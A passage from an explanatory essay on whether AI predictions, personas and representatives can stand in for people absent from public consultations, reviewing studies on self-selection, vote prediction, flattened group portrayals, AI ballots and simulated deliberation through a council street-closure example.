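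Expert review is good for checking whether the software has read the replies correctly, but the experts read the same replies, so they can't tell from them what everyone else thinks. The water industry serves nearly everyone in England and Wales, and 50,000 responses come from fewer than one person in a thousand. If the public were evenly split on some reform and its supporters were twice as likely to write in, two thirds of the replies would be in favour. That 17-point error is as large as the typical error from asking nine people at random.

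Self-selection is somewhat less harmful in Consult because its main job is to find themes. An underrepresented group can still get its concern onto a list of themes if a few of its members write in. If nobody from the group writes in, even better software would have no theme to find.

Large totals can also mislead readers about how many people replied. Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, criticises the Canadian government's report on its 30-day consultation about AI, for which four language models helped to identify common themes in 64,600 responses to 26 questions. If each answer counts as a response and most people answered every question, about 2,500 people could have produced that total.

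A national successor to the Bowling Green exercise used random selection instead. PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide* describes a group of about 2,500 Americans, with five from every congressional district, balanced by gender, age, race, party and education. A minority that makes up 2 percent of the country would have about 50 members in the group, enough for its view to show up in the national results. The five people from any one district would usually include no one from that minority, so a local council could not use them as a sample of its own residents. People can also decline a random invitation, and Meng's ρ is nonzero again if those who accept think differently from those who decline.

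### Whom people accept as a stand-in

Absent people may have their own views on who could speak for them. Kalayci and colleagues showed the same 1,151 people pairs of imaginary citizens' assembly members and asked which member of each pair would represent them better. Each profile gave a gender, age group, region, type of area, ethnicity, level of education and disability status. Profiles for a general assembly also gave a party, and those for an assembly on climate change gave a level of climate concern. Another 576 people saw both party and climate concern.

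The researchers assigned traits at random, so they could measure how much less often people chose a member who differed from them on each trait. Party mattered most for the general assembly. For the climate assembly, climate concern mattered most when the profiles left out party, but came second to party when they included both. Age and region generally came next. Younger people seemed to care most about age. For the general assembly, those aged 16 to 29 were 21 percentage points less likely to choose a member from another age group.

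Disability status had one of the smaller effects, but that is an average over everyone who answered, so it is a poor guide to how much the trait matters to disabled people. Another reason for caution is that someone can want a group, such as carers, included in the assembly without wanting a member of that group as their own representative. One participant did not think that ethnicity, gender or disability should decide who represented them personally, but still wanted people from those groups in the assembly.

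When the researchers asked the 576 people what other traits would help, the most common suggestions were about how a member behaves, such as listening and being open to other views. Family or household status came up 19 times, as often as education and general capability.

The study shows whom people would choose before an assembly meets. Its participants never saw a full panel or read an assembly's decisions, so it cannot show whether people like the results better when members resemble them. The carer might well choose the student to represent her because they vote for the same party, but he rated statement A as highly as statement B and would have had no reason to ask for an exemption.

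## Predicting the views that were not given

If no participant will raise the carer's problem, the council could use software to predict her view. The accuracy of such a prediction depends mostly on what information the software has about the person. It may have her votes on related comments, a paragraph in her own words, or only a few facts such as her age, sex and postcode. The carer never took part, so the council has only the few facts.

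### Filling the gaps in a table of votes

Most people on Polis leave some of their views unrecorded, because nobody has time to vote on every comment. A Taiwanese discussion about ride-sharing rules drew 197 comments, and each participant voted on an average of 10.57 of them (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022, *Representation with Incomplete Votes*). In a table with a row for each person and a column for each comment, about 95 percent of the cells would be empty.

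*Collaborative filtering* fills an empty cell by looking at how people with similar votes judged that comment, much as an online shop recommends products. A common version, *matrix factorisation*, gives every person and every comment a short list of numbers. It predicts the vote of person *i* on comment *j* as

vote = pᵢ₁qⱼ₁ + pᵢ₂qⱼ₂ + … + pᵢᵣqⱼᵣ

Here the *p*s describe the person, the *q*s describe the comment, and *r* is the length of each list. The software chooses the numbers that best reproduce the votes people did cast. One position in the lists may capture attitudes to cars, although nobody programmed the software to do this.

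The method needs some votes from each person. If someone has cast none, the software has no data for choosing her *p*s, and it can do little better than predict the average vote for her on every comment. A few votes may not help much either. If the carer had voted only on comments about café tables and cycle lanes, the software would predict her view of an exemption for disabled passengers from the votes of people who agreed with her on those comments.

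A language model can also use the wording of the comments. In an early test on Polis, researchers gave a model a participant's past votes and asked whether that person would agree with another comment. The model's probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated, so when it gave a 90 percent chance of agreement, people agreed about 90 percent of the time. But calibration describes all the predictions together. If 2 percent of the predictions made at 90 percent concerned carers, and all of those were wrong, the overall rate of agreement could still be 90 percent.

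Halpern and colleagues used matrix factorisation only to complete old Polis data for their experiments. For live use they would rather ask people, because they doubt that predicted votes could support a guarantee of fair representation. In one of their examples, half the voters approve only of comment 1, and the other half approve of both comment 2 and comment 3. Each comment has 50 percent support, but a slate of two that omits comment 1 leaves half the voters without any comment they approve of. Nobody can tell which comment must be included unless some voters have judged at least two of the three. If everyone in the Taiwanese discussion had voted on ten or eleven comments chosen at random, only about one participant in 380 would have judged any particular pair.

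Halpern and colleagues therefore choose which comments to show each newcomer based on earlier votes. If the software fixes those choices in advance, the number of voters it needs can grow with at least the eleventh power of the number of comments. If it adapts them as votes come in, the number grows only slightly faster than the number of comments. In simulations on 13 Polis conversations, with 20 votes per person, their best method met a demanding standard of fair representation in 83 percent of cases. Matrix factorisation had supplied most of the votes in those simulations, so the figure partly depends on those guesses being realistic. Choosing comments more carefully also helps only with people who log in.

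Policy choices are somewhat predictable too. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used data from volunteers who chose between pairs of policies during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The 67 policies came from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. Six language models, trained further on some of these choices, predicted other choices correctly 70 to 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They were more accurate than a rule that always matched left-wing voters with Lula's policies and right-wing voters with Bolsonaro's, so their predictions reflected more than party loyalty. But they were more accurate for younger, liberal and college-educated people, so a council that relied on them would misjudge other residents more often.

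### Predicting from a person's own words

The agreement predictor in a drafting system works from a person's own text. Fish and colleagues call such a prediction a *discriminative query*. Their proof of fairness assumes that these predictions are always right, and they test separately how accurately a language model makes them. They report accurate predictions in their abortion survey, but participants typically spent about five times as long describing their views there as the Habermas Machine allowed.

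Predicting people's views is difficult because they leave things out. The father's paragraph is about his children's safety, so an agreement predictor would probably expect him to dislike an exemption that lets some cars through. He might welcome it if his mother uses a wheelchair, but the system could not learn that from what he wrote. On any subject he did not mention, he is in much the same position as someone who stayed at home, except that the system can ask him.

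The council could predict the carer's views from text only if it already had something she had written, such as an old letter about parking.

### Predicting from demographics alone

For someone who has neither voted nor commented, researchers usually put a profile into a prompt and tell the model to answer as that person. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) recount in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* that in 2023 a language model could reproduce some overall survey results from demographic profiles alone. Other researchers soon found that models' opinions did not match those of real demographic groups, and that the answers changed with the format of the question.

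Recent tests of whether models can predict individuals are discouraging. *General Decision Models* (2026) compared how well systems predicted 277,500 survey answers from respondents' demographic profiles alone, and the best got about 40 percent right. That figure means little without a baseline. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) provides one, a simple lookup from demographics to answers that uses no language model. The lookup was right 58.9 percent of the time on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, and none of the four models tested beat it. On the World Values Survey, which covers many countries, the models fell 13.9 to 21.8 percentage points short of the lookup.

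*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) reports a similar result for Europe. Within each country, the correlation between the model's predictions and people's real answers averaged 0.027, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. An ordinary regression on age, gender, education, income and left-right position typically reached 0.210. The model did especially badly on questions about money and health. For how people felt about their household income, the correlation was 0.47 for the regression and −0.148 for the model, so the model's predictions tended to run opposite to the real answers.

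Even the regression predicted people's answers poorly. Its correlation of 0.21 accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in those answers (0.21² ≈ 0.04). Most of what people think is not in their demographic profile, so a more capable model could match the regression and still predict the carer's views poorly.

Predicting individuals can also conflict with describing a population. Suppose that 70 percent of people with a certain profile support closing the street. A model that predicts "support" for all of them is right 70 percent of the time, but its predictions show unanimous support. A model that predicts "support" for a random 70 percent of them gets the total right but is correct about individuals only 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations can* (2026) found that changes that improved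 individual predictions sometimes made the overall distribution worse. It also found that, on a question about vaccine safety, the average error for Republicans was between 1.4 and 2.7 times the error for Democrats, depending on the model.

### Close to the average, wrong about the group

A council may not need to predict individuals if it can predict groups, and the published accuracy for groups often looks high. *Population Fidelity* (2026) explains why that can mislead. It compared models with a baseline that predicted the overall average for every group, and the baseline was at least as accurate in 157 of 164 tests. Most groups' answers are close to the average, so a model can score well without capturing how groups differ. In York, 61 percent of disabled respondents and 67 percent of others supported the car-free streets. A prediction of 65 percent for both would be within four points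 each time but would contain no information about disabled people.

For a drafting system, a prediction like that is no better than leaving the person out. If a model gives the carer the five residents' average ratings of statements A and B, the council can report six ballots instead of five, but the averages stay the same and A still wins, although she would have rated B four points higher.

Jang and colleagues tested whether newer models do better on group differences. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6-sol 640 short fictional biographies of Koreans, balanced by sex, age, education and region, and asked each persona eight policy questions from national surveys. The personas' answers differed by an average of 29 percentage points from those of real people in the same demographic groups. Nearly all the personas preferred flexible work for parents to higher parental-leave pay, compared with 61 percent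 of real respondents. In 110 comparisons between groups, the personas matched the real respondents on which group was more in favour 49 times, reversed the order 51 times and tied 10 times. Five other models did no better on these comparisons.

Adding more than four demographic facts to the profiles did not help. The average gap from the overall survey results was 41 points without a profile, 30 with the four facts, and 31 with the whole biography.

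Using real people's records helped models predict which groups would be more supportive of a proposal. In 2017, South Korea asked a panel of citizens whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from real survey respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party. Where two groups clearly differed, the models usually identified which one was keener on building. They were much worse at predicting the level of support. Of the real panel members who took a side, 57 percent initially wanted to resume, while the figure for the agents ranged from 29 to 89 percent depending on the model. When asked directly, all six models answered correctly that the panel had recommended resuming.

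A model can also get a group difference right for the wrong reason. *Necessary for What?* (2026) found that the differences models produced between groups depended more on the demographic label in the prompt than on the individual respondent. The usual test checks only whether a model reproduces known group differences, so it does not reveal this. If the carer's profile contained the words "cares for a disabled relative", the model's answer would mostly reflect what it associates with those words.

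### Flattened groups

Those associations often come from outsiders. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, asked 3,200 people questions such as what life is like for a member of a given group in America. For each of 16 demographic identities, some respondents belonged to the group and others only imagined belonging to it. The researchers then told four models from 2023 to answer as a member of the group, and measured which set of human answers the models' answers resembled more.

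When the models answered questions about life in America as people with impaired vision, their answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons. The result was similar for non-binary people and stronger for White people. There was little effect on tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", although blind people have opinions about immigration that have nothing to do with pictures.

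The researchers trace this to the training text, which rarely records who wrote it. The words "blind person" appear mainly in writing about blind people, much of it by sighted people. They point out that relatives and carers of autistic people have often campaigned for medical treatment when autistic people wanted accommodation and less stigma. A model trained on writing by both groups cannot reliably separate their views.

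Wang and colleagues also found *flattening*, where a model's answers for a group vary less than the group's own. When they sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. Training rewards a model for producing the most likely wording, so unusual opinions disappear. Raising the *temperature*, which makes the output more random, produced nonsense before the answers varied as much as real people's. Prompting with a name common among Black Americans instead of the label "Black man" or "Black woman" often brought answers closer to the group's own, but names don't indicate that someone is blind or a carer.

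These were old models, but flattening still occurs in newer ones. In the Korean study, two GPT-6-sol personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same two priorities from a list 46 to 47 percent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 percent for two real people matched in the same way.

Flattening is particularly bad for a minority within a minority. If a model simulated 100 disabled residents of York, it could make nearly all of them like the car-free streets, as most disabled respondents did. The council would then think it had consulted the people it had missed.

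### What models leave out of public comments

Surveys offer a fixed list of answers, but a group statement needs reasons and practical details. American rulemaking offers a way to test whether models can supply these, because federal agencies publish proposed rules and invite anyone to comment before finalising them. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collects 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. When an agency changed or added a provision, it adopted wording from a matching comment in 11 to 26 percent of cases.

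One proposal would have required airlines to tell passengers when their wheelchairs had been loaded. A commenter argued that passengers needed to know when a wheelchair had not been loaded. Under the final rule, airlines must tell passengers before the cabin door closes whether their wheelchair has been loaded, and tell them if it did not fit.

The researchers gave five language models, ranging from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5, the proposed provisions from 558 rulemakings without the comments. They asked the models to predict the points commenters would make. Another model then compared these predictions with 43,371 points that people had made. The test resembles the council's problem, except that here the missing views are publicly available.

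Only 18 to 30 percent of the models' points matched one that a person had made, and the models produced 27 to 40 percent of the points that people made. A much larger share of the models' ways of arguing and writing, 65 to 82 percent, matched those of real people. The low match on points shows that reading the models' output is a poor substitute for reading the comments, though a point that no commenter made may still be a good one.

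The researchers also sorted the points by type of argument, for GPT-5-mini and for people.

| Type of argument | GPT-5-mini | People |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural, such as "this provision lacks clarity" | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| Technical | 16.9% | 22.1% |
| Legal | 12.4% | 16.2% |
| Economic | 5.1% | 13.6% |
| About values, such as fairness | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| From personal experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

People did not often argue from experience, and the model almost never did. GPT-5-mini also asked for changes to a provision 86 percent of the time and opposed it outright 5 percent of the time, while people opposed provisions 30 percent of the time. People commented on 46 percent of the provisions in a proposal, while the models commented on 78 to 99 percent. A model standing in for the carer would probably ask the council to clarify its delivery hours, but it would be unlikely to mention that her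 brother can walk only a few steps.

The researchers also had each model write as seven kinds of commenter, including a labour union, an industry group and a private individual. This changed the share of the models' points that matched a real one by at most 2.2 percentage points. The models covered 12 to 27 percentage points more of what people had said, but mostly because four of the five wrote three to six times as many points. Points written as a particular group were hardly more likely to match that group's real comments than anyone else's. The assigned role did affect which side the model took. When GPT-5 and a union addressed the same thing, GPT-5 agreed with the union 76 percent of the time when writing as a government body and 51 percent when writing as an individual.

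Giving the models facts worked better. When GPT-5 could use evidence from comments on other rules, the share of its points that matched a real one rose from 18.1 to 24.7 percent. Spangher and colleagues conclude that "the missing ingredient is information, not instruction". A side experiment on citations supports this conclusion. People cited a statute in 15.9 percent of their points, and the models did so in 1.0 percent. When a model was told to argue from the law, it cited a statute in 85.8 percent of its points, but it had probably invented many of the citations. When it was given real evidence, it cited one in 26.4 percent.

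The conclusion is plausible, but the main experiment supports it only modestly. The extra evidence reduced the share of real points that GPT-5 covered from 37.8 to 28.6 percent, and made GPT-5-mini's points match real ones only slightly more often. The researchers also used only one simple prompt for each kind of commenter, and they acknowledge that more elaborate prompts might do better. For the carer, though, the conclusion holds largely regardless of the experiment, because neither an instruction to write as a carer nor comments on other people's rules would include the distance from the car park to the pharmacy.

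The study's evidence that models leave out certain groups is much weaker than its evidence that they leave out certain kinds of argument. Most of the models agreed least often with labour unions and most often with government or industry. But other human commenters also seem to disagree with unions, and when the researchers checked whose points the models reproduced, no group was over- or under-represented by more than a few percent.

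### Correcting predictions with a few real answers

Predictions can still be useful if the council checks some of them. Suppose a model predicts that 70 percent of the people who did not take part would approve of the statement. The council then contacts a random sample of them. The model had predicted 68 percent approval in this sample, and the real figure is 50 percent. The predictions were 18 points too high for the people the council reached, so it subtracts 18 points from the prediction for everyone:

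estimate = average prediction for all absent people + average of (real answer − prediction) among those contacted

= 70 + (50 − 68) = 52 percent

Survey statisticians call this a *difference estimator*. If the contacted people are a random sample, it is right on average however bad the model is, because the correction removes any error the predictions share. The same sum can be written as 50 + (70 − 68), which starts from the real answers and adds two points because the model predicts slightly less favourable views for the contacted people than for absent people in general.

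The model's benefit depends on how well its predictions distinguish between individuals. If the predictions have a correlation of *r* with real answers, and the council scales them well, then *m* real answers give about as precise an estimate as *m*/(1 − *r*²) answers would without a model. With 100 people contacted, that is 105 answers at the regression's typical correlation of 0.21 and still 100 at the language model's 0.027. A correlation of 0.7 would nearly double the effective sample size, but predictions from demographics alone have far lower correlations. Badly scaled predictions can make the estimate less precise than using the real answers alone.

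Some evidence suggests that the combination works when the model has more to learn from. In the Brazilian data, Gudiño-Rosero found that a random sample together with a language model's predictions estimated overall preferences more accurately than the sample alone. The "population" in that test was everyone who had volunteered for the experiment, so it does not show what would happen with people who had never taken part.

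The correction fails if the people who answer the council's call differ from those who don't, for the reasons Meng's equation describes. It can also miss a large error about a small group. Among 100 absent people contacted at random, about two would regularly drive a disabled relative. If the model had predicted 70 percent approval among these carers and the truth was 10 percent, their answers would shift the overall estimate by only about one point. To learn what carers think, the council would have to contact perhaps 50 of them and calculate a separate correction. It would then have 50 real answers from carers, and could also ask for their reasons. Her brother cannot give a real answer, so the council has no way to correct a prediction about him.

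## Giving absent people an AI representative

A prediction gives the council a number for the carer, while an AI representative takes part in the exercise in her place. In some designs it ranks the drafts as well as commenting on them, and mistakes in the ranking are harder to catch. If the representative raises a concern that the carer doesn't have, the five residents can question it, ignore it or phone someone who would know. If it ranks the drafts wrongly, the software counts a ballot against her interests, and nobody has a reason to check it.

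### The standard of equal outcomes

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025; the work dates from 2023) examines what makes a good representative. Jarrett and colleagues consider it too strict to require that a representative write exactly what the person would have written, since much of a person's wording has no effect on the result. Requiring only a close imitation can be too lenient, because small differences at one step can grow over the following steps.

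They propose comparing outcomes instead. A representative is good if the final statement is worth as much to people as the one that would have emerged had the real person taken part. Their measure of how far a representative falls short is

gap = max over τ and Q of L(E[Q(ω)], E[Q(ω′)])

ω is the final statement when the real people act, and ω′ is the final statement when representatives act. Q gives the value of a statement to each participant, E averages over the statements that might result, and L measures how far apart the two sets of values are. τ is the drafting procedure. Because of the maximum, the representative has to do well under the least favourable procedure and valuation considered.

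The carer might have written three sentences about her brother and the pharmacy. If her representative wrote only "Let cars carrying disabled passengers through", and either version would have led to statement B, the representative would have done its job.

But faults in the drafting system distort the standard. Suppose the system ignores any critique that only one person makes. The council then gets statement A whether or not the carer takes part, and she rates it 2 either way. The gap is zero, so a representative would count as perfect even if what it wrote had nothing to do with her views.

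### Standing in for one step

Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on records from the Habermas Machine experiments. The records cover 1,662 rounds of discussion, each on one question, among 2,290 people in groups of three to five. The researchers trained two models on most of the records and tested them on 462 people who were not in the training data. The models had 1 billion and 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards.

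The models replaced people only in writing critiques. Each person had already written an opinion on the question. The model received that opinion, the draft statement, and what the person had written about other questions, then wrote a critique. The drafting system used that critique to revise the statement.

Critiques from models without the special training led to statements with clearly lower estimated agreement. With the training, estimated agreement fell only slightly or not at all, whether the researchers replaced one person's critique or the whole group's. Adding a person's past writing to their opinion helped the model imitate their critiques much more than adding a demographic profile did. Once the model had the past writing, the profile made almost no difference.

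In one example, a participant supported a tax on great wealth but wrote that, "as I said earlier", it should not be so severe that wealthy people leave. The trained 30-billion-parameter model generated the same reservation, which it could have taken from the participant's opinion. The trained 1-billion-parameter model produced only agreement with the draft and praise for its nuance.

The experiment therefore resembles the case of the café owner who writes a paragraph and then leaves to open the café, but not the carer's case, because the council has no paragraph from her. The researchers list extending the method to the opinion itself as future work.

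Nobody asked the participants what they thought of the revised statements, either. A model estimated how much they would agree, and a larger language model compared the new statements with those based on real critiques. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that only people's own endorsement can properly settle whether a representative is faithful.

The larger model detected fairly little difference when only one person's critique changed, even if an untrained model had written the replacement. The researchers think this is because of the drafting system, which they observed disregarding outlying critiques. That would hurt the carer, whose critique would probably be the outlier. This need not conflict with Tessler and colleagues' finding that revised drafts gave minorities extra weight, because their measure tracked which side of a yes-or-no question a text took, and a critique about disabled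 passengers can be an outlier on either side.

Jarrett and colleagues intend AI representatives for simulations, such as testing a new drafting procedure before people use it. They do not advocate using them to replace people in real decisions.

### What a representative says when it knows little

Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model what happens when people tell their representatives only part of what they think. Each person's preference is a single number, θ. The representative starts from a default, μ, which is the model's idea of what people in general prefer. The position it expresses is, on average,

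λθ + (1 − λ)μ

where λ runs from 0, if the person has revealed nothing, to 1, if she has revealed everything. The group's decision is the average of the representatives' positions. Each person wants a decision close to her own preference but also finds it costly to explain herself.

For the main street, let 0 mean open to all cars and 10 closed to all cars. The father prefers 9, the carer prefers 2 and the model's default is 7. If both take part directly, the decision is 5.5. If both use representatives with λ at 0.5, the representatives argue for 8 and 4.5, and the decision is 6.25. The father gains and the carer loses because his preference is closer to the default.

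Chen and colleagues measure each person's loss as the squared distance between the decision and that person's preference. In the example, the father's loss falls from 12.25 to 7.56 and the carer's rises from 12.25 to 18.06, so the total rises from 24.5 to about 25.6. They prove that representatives can never bring the total below what direct participation achieves. Representatives can still be worthwhile once the effort of taking part is included, and a carer with no free evenings might accept being represented less accurately if she would otherwise have no say.

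People whose preferences lie further from the default have more reason to explain themselves, so the carer should reveal more than the father. People also reveal more when they expect an opponent to pull the decision away from them, while people with similar preferences are tempted to leave the explaining to each other. But the model assumes that explaining is an equal burden for everyone, which is doubtful for someone who provides constant care. It also assumes that revealing everything is an infinite burden, so it is unsurprising that nobody in the model does so.

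This is a theory about two people and has no data behind it, but it describes the carer's situation clearly. She has told the council nothing, so λ is 0 and her representative would argue for the default of 7, regardless of her views. The father's position is 9, so including her representative would move the decision to 8, which happens to be closer to what she wants. If the default were 10, the representative would move the decision further away.

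### Votes for people who stay away

*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) reports the most direct test of AI votes. Language models filled in ballots for more than 50,000 simulated voters, each based on a real person's details. Some of these people had voted in American national elections between 2012 and 2020, and others in a 2023 vote in which residents of the Swiss city of Aarau chose local projects to fund from a public budget.

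The researchers compared AI ballots with people's own by how each ranked pairs of options. The match was 84.5 percent in the American elections, where voters had two options. In Aarau, where voters had many projects to choose from, it was 28 percent for a practice vote in a survey and under 6 percent for the actual vote.

The choice between statements A and B resembles the American case in having only two options, but party loyalty makes American votes unusually predictable, and no one could infer from the carer's politics that she needs to drive to the pharmacy. The Aarau models also had much more information than the council has, including people's survey answers about which kinds of project they favoured. Removing those answers reduced the match more than removing any other information.

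The AI voters matched the real voters more closely in overall results than in individual ballots, especially under the *method of equal shares*. This method divides the budget equally among voters and funds a project if its supporters' shares can pay for it. Under this method and a second proportional one, the AI voters' winners matched the real ones by about 70 percent on average. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that fair voting rules can make up for many of the AI's mistakes.

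Part of this resilience has nothing to do with AI, because cheap projects need few supporters under equal shares and so tend to win regardless of who votes. When the researchers removed 80 percent of the voters without adding AI ballots, 84 percent of the winning projects still won. A good match between overall results is therefore weak evidence that the AI ballots represented anyone accurately. A council publishing a single statement would lack this protection, since it cannot fund several small projects to satisfy different groups.

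The researchers also tested whether AI ballots could make up for low turnout. They identified voters who seemed likely to abstain because of low political engagement, weak digital skills or distrust of institutions, removed their ballots, and had a model vote for them. The AI ballots reversed some of the change that abstention had made to the result. They reversed up to 50 percent more of it when they covered three quarters of the 126 least engaged voters than when the missing voters were a random group.

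None of these people had really abstained. They had all voted and answered surveys, which gave the researchers enough information to imitate them and check the result. The carer has done neither. Someone who stays away because she distrusts the council might also object to its software voting in her name. Majumdar and colleagues recognise this, and limit the idea to people who want to take part but face obstacles. They do not recommend replacing voters, and hope these people would eventually vote for themselves and no longer need AI ballots.

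### Changing its mind as she would

A representative that stays for the whole process also has to respond to new drafts. The residents revise their views as they read them, and the carer might too. She might accept a ban that started at ten if the pharmacy opened at eight. To stand in for her, a model would have to change its position when she would, and only for reasons that would persuade her.

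Jang and colleagues, who found that AI personas poorly reproduced Korean survey answers, also had the personas debate in groups of six. Between 35 and 50 percent changed sides over three rounds. Persuasion does not fully explain these changes, because many personas also changed sides when the researchers repeated the debates with each one seeing only its own contributions. In five of the six models tested, the groups ended up in nearly the same place as before.

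AI agents changed their positions far less when researchers gave them a one-line reminder of where they had started. An absent carer's AI representative might therefore hold its position or give it up easily, depending on how a programmer worded its instructions. Jang and colleagues built agents from the records of real respondents in the 2017 nuclear power exercise, but even these agents' views did not change as the real panel's had.

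Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used AI agents to recreate 100 human groups that had discussed a puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent was given the answer that one real participant had held before the discussion. Among the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51 percent of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85 percent of the agent groups in a model's ordinary chat mode and 96 percent in its reasoning mode.

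The extra agreement did not mean that the agents were right. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 74 percent of the reasoning-mode groups agreed on a wrong answer.

The agents also tended to abandon their assigned answers. Only 35 percent in chat mode and 17 percent in reasoning mode kept them throughout. Abandoning a wrong answer to a puzzle is sensible, but a representative that abandoned the carer's request for an exemption would have failed her, and the council might then report that even the carers agreed.

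It is unclear whether this would happen in a dispute about values. In a small test with 20 people, based on a classroom discussion of AI in hiring, Shao found the opposite, with agents changing their opinions less than the students had and agreeing too little. The council could not correct for the error without knowing whether its agents agreed too much or too little.

### Reasoning from different perspectives

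Agreement alone is a crude measure of a good discussion, because people can understand each other better and still disagree. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, uses a measure called the *Deliberative Reason Index* that allows for this. Before and after a discussion, participants rate a list of considerations, such as "people must be able to reach the pharmacy", and rank a list of policies. The index is

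DRI = 1 − (2/p) × Σ |ρ(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) − ρ(Pᵢ, Pⱼ)|

The sum runs over all *p* pairs of participants. For each pair, ρ(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) is the correlation between their ratings of the considerations, and ρ(Pᵢ, Pⱼ) is the correlation between their rankings of the policies. A score of 1 means people agree about policies exactly as much as they agree about what matters.

Suppose the father and the carer care about much the same things, with a correlation of 0.8, but their policy rankings have a correlation of only 0.2. The difference is 0.6, so their score is 1 − 2 × 0.6, or −0.2. If discussion shows them that an exemption would serve both their concerns, and the correlation between their policy rankings rises to 0.7, their score becomes 0.8. They would score the maximum of 1 if both correlations were −0.5, because their disagreement about policy would then match their disagreement about what matters.

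Flechtner reviews 1,980 runs with groups of five AI agents on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had discussed. A third of the runs had no discussion and served as a baseline. The agents' contributions scored about as well for respect, reasoning and engagement as those in a European deliberative poll, but the index rose much less than it had in the human assemblies. A smaller trial of 60 discussions gave the agents distinct personas built from real participants' ratings of the considerations.

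| Measure | People | AI groups, told how to deliberate well | AI groups with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity of views before discussion | 18.8 | 6.5 | 27.7 |
| Change in the index | +0.099 | +0.029 | −0.058 |
| Change in agreement about considerations | +0.077 | | +0.066 |
| Change in agreement about policies | +0.104 | | −0.008 |

The changes of −0.058 and −0.008 are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The personas made the agents' starting views more varied than people's, but the agents still didn't deliberate like people. The human participants converged more on policies than on considerations, whereas the agents converged only on considerations. Flechtner concludes that models can produce the style of a good discussion without the reasoning that makes it valuable.

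This evidence counts against treating a simulated debate as a substitute for a real one. It is less relevant to one AI representative among five residents, because every group in the study consisted entirely of models. The persona trial covered only three topics and two models. The agents did best on a local planning question, about a bridge in Fremantle, and poorly on contested questions such as a policy on begging. A decision about one main street might therefore be among the easier cases.

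The index also doesn't test whether an agent knows what a particular absent person needs. A representative could reason consistently from the belief that carers mainly want cheaper parking, and the council still wouldn't learn about the walk to the pharmacy.

### Raising a concern people forgot

Flechtner also criticises *The Empty Chair*, in which a model supplied missing perspectives to a student assembly. He objects that a persona cannot weigh trade-offs as a real member of the group would. But he accepts AI tools that raise considerations for people to judge themselves, and much of what happened in the assembly fits that description.

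The assembly brought together 19 students for three days to discuss how their university should cut its carbon emissions. Most already cared about the subject, and no university staff took part. In one session, small groups talked for half an hour while the software transcribed them. GPT-4o then generated three fictional people whom the decisions might affect, each with a short biography. The students chose one and read what that person might object to and what they might find missing from the discussion. The software could also suggest a question for a panel of experts.

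The students gave the tool an average rating of 6.16 for sparking discussion of missing perspectives, compared with 5.61 for overall usefulness and 5.42 for the questions it generated. Several of the invented people ran small businesses and worried about costs. Prompted by this, two groups proposed questions about the effect on local firms. The groups didn't use most of the generated questions, and students complained that they were too general or repeated what was already on the list.

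The questions were general partly because the model was instructed to keep them "relatively general, not too specific to the background of the stakeholder". The prompt also listed groups that might have been left out, such as other university members and local residents. A better prompt might produce more specific questions, but the model would still lack any local facts it had not been given.

No business owner or member of university staff judged whether the software had represented them well, as the researchers acknowledge. The study also had no comparison group, such as students who played the missing roles without AI.

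Participants' impressions can be misleading. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) reports two experiments in which 879 people decided in groups how to divide money among charities. Participants preferred discussions with an AI facilitator, mainly because they found them more inclusive, but neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed that participation had become more equal.

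One student feared that the tool might keep diverse voices out of assemblies by becoming a "poor substitute" for inviting them. When the software invented a facilities worker, a student remarked that such people know more than the university's president about where energy is wasted. The worry about substitution was realistic on a campus, because the university presumably employed facilities workers and the organisers could have invited one.

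### Using the voices of real people

Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe a system based on interviews in which an AI asked 90 Americans about the minimum wage and whether companies should hire domestic workers first. Users draft a policy on one of these subjects. A language model then predicts how strongly each interviewee would support it, and users can listen to clips of that person explaining their experiences and reasons.

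The researchers randomly assigned 44 students to one of two versions. One version let students explore the interviewees' profiles and hear the clips, while the other showed only the distribution of predicted support. Students who could hear the clips rated their understanding of other people's views at 5.60 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.72 in the other group. Their policies also acknowledged opposing views more often, scoring 0.59 versus 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

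Predicted support reached about 70 to 75 percent in both groups. Students without the clips could raise predicted support by making the text vaguer. One described adding words that "kind of mask the meaning of the statement itself". A council that relied on predicted votes could not have told whether a text engaged with people's objections or hid them.

The predictions matched interviewees' votes 82 percent of the time, but Ravi and colleagues checked this only for the two policies the interviewees had voted on before their interviews. Nobody asked the interviewees whether the clips represented them fairly or what they thought of the students' revised policies. When one student added a subsidy for small businesses, the predicted support did not change.

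The study is small, and hearing the clips was only one of several differences between the two versions. Still, it suggests a better use of AI for the carer than inventing her opinions. The council could interview a few carers by phone at times that suited them and play the relevant parts to the five residents, so that the process included the carers' views in their own words.

### A voice without a ballot

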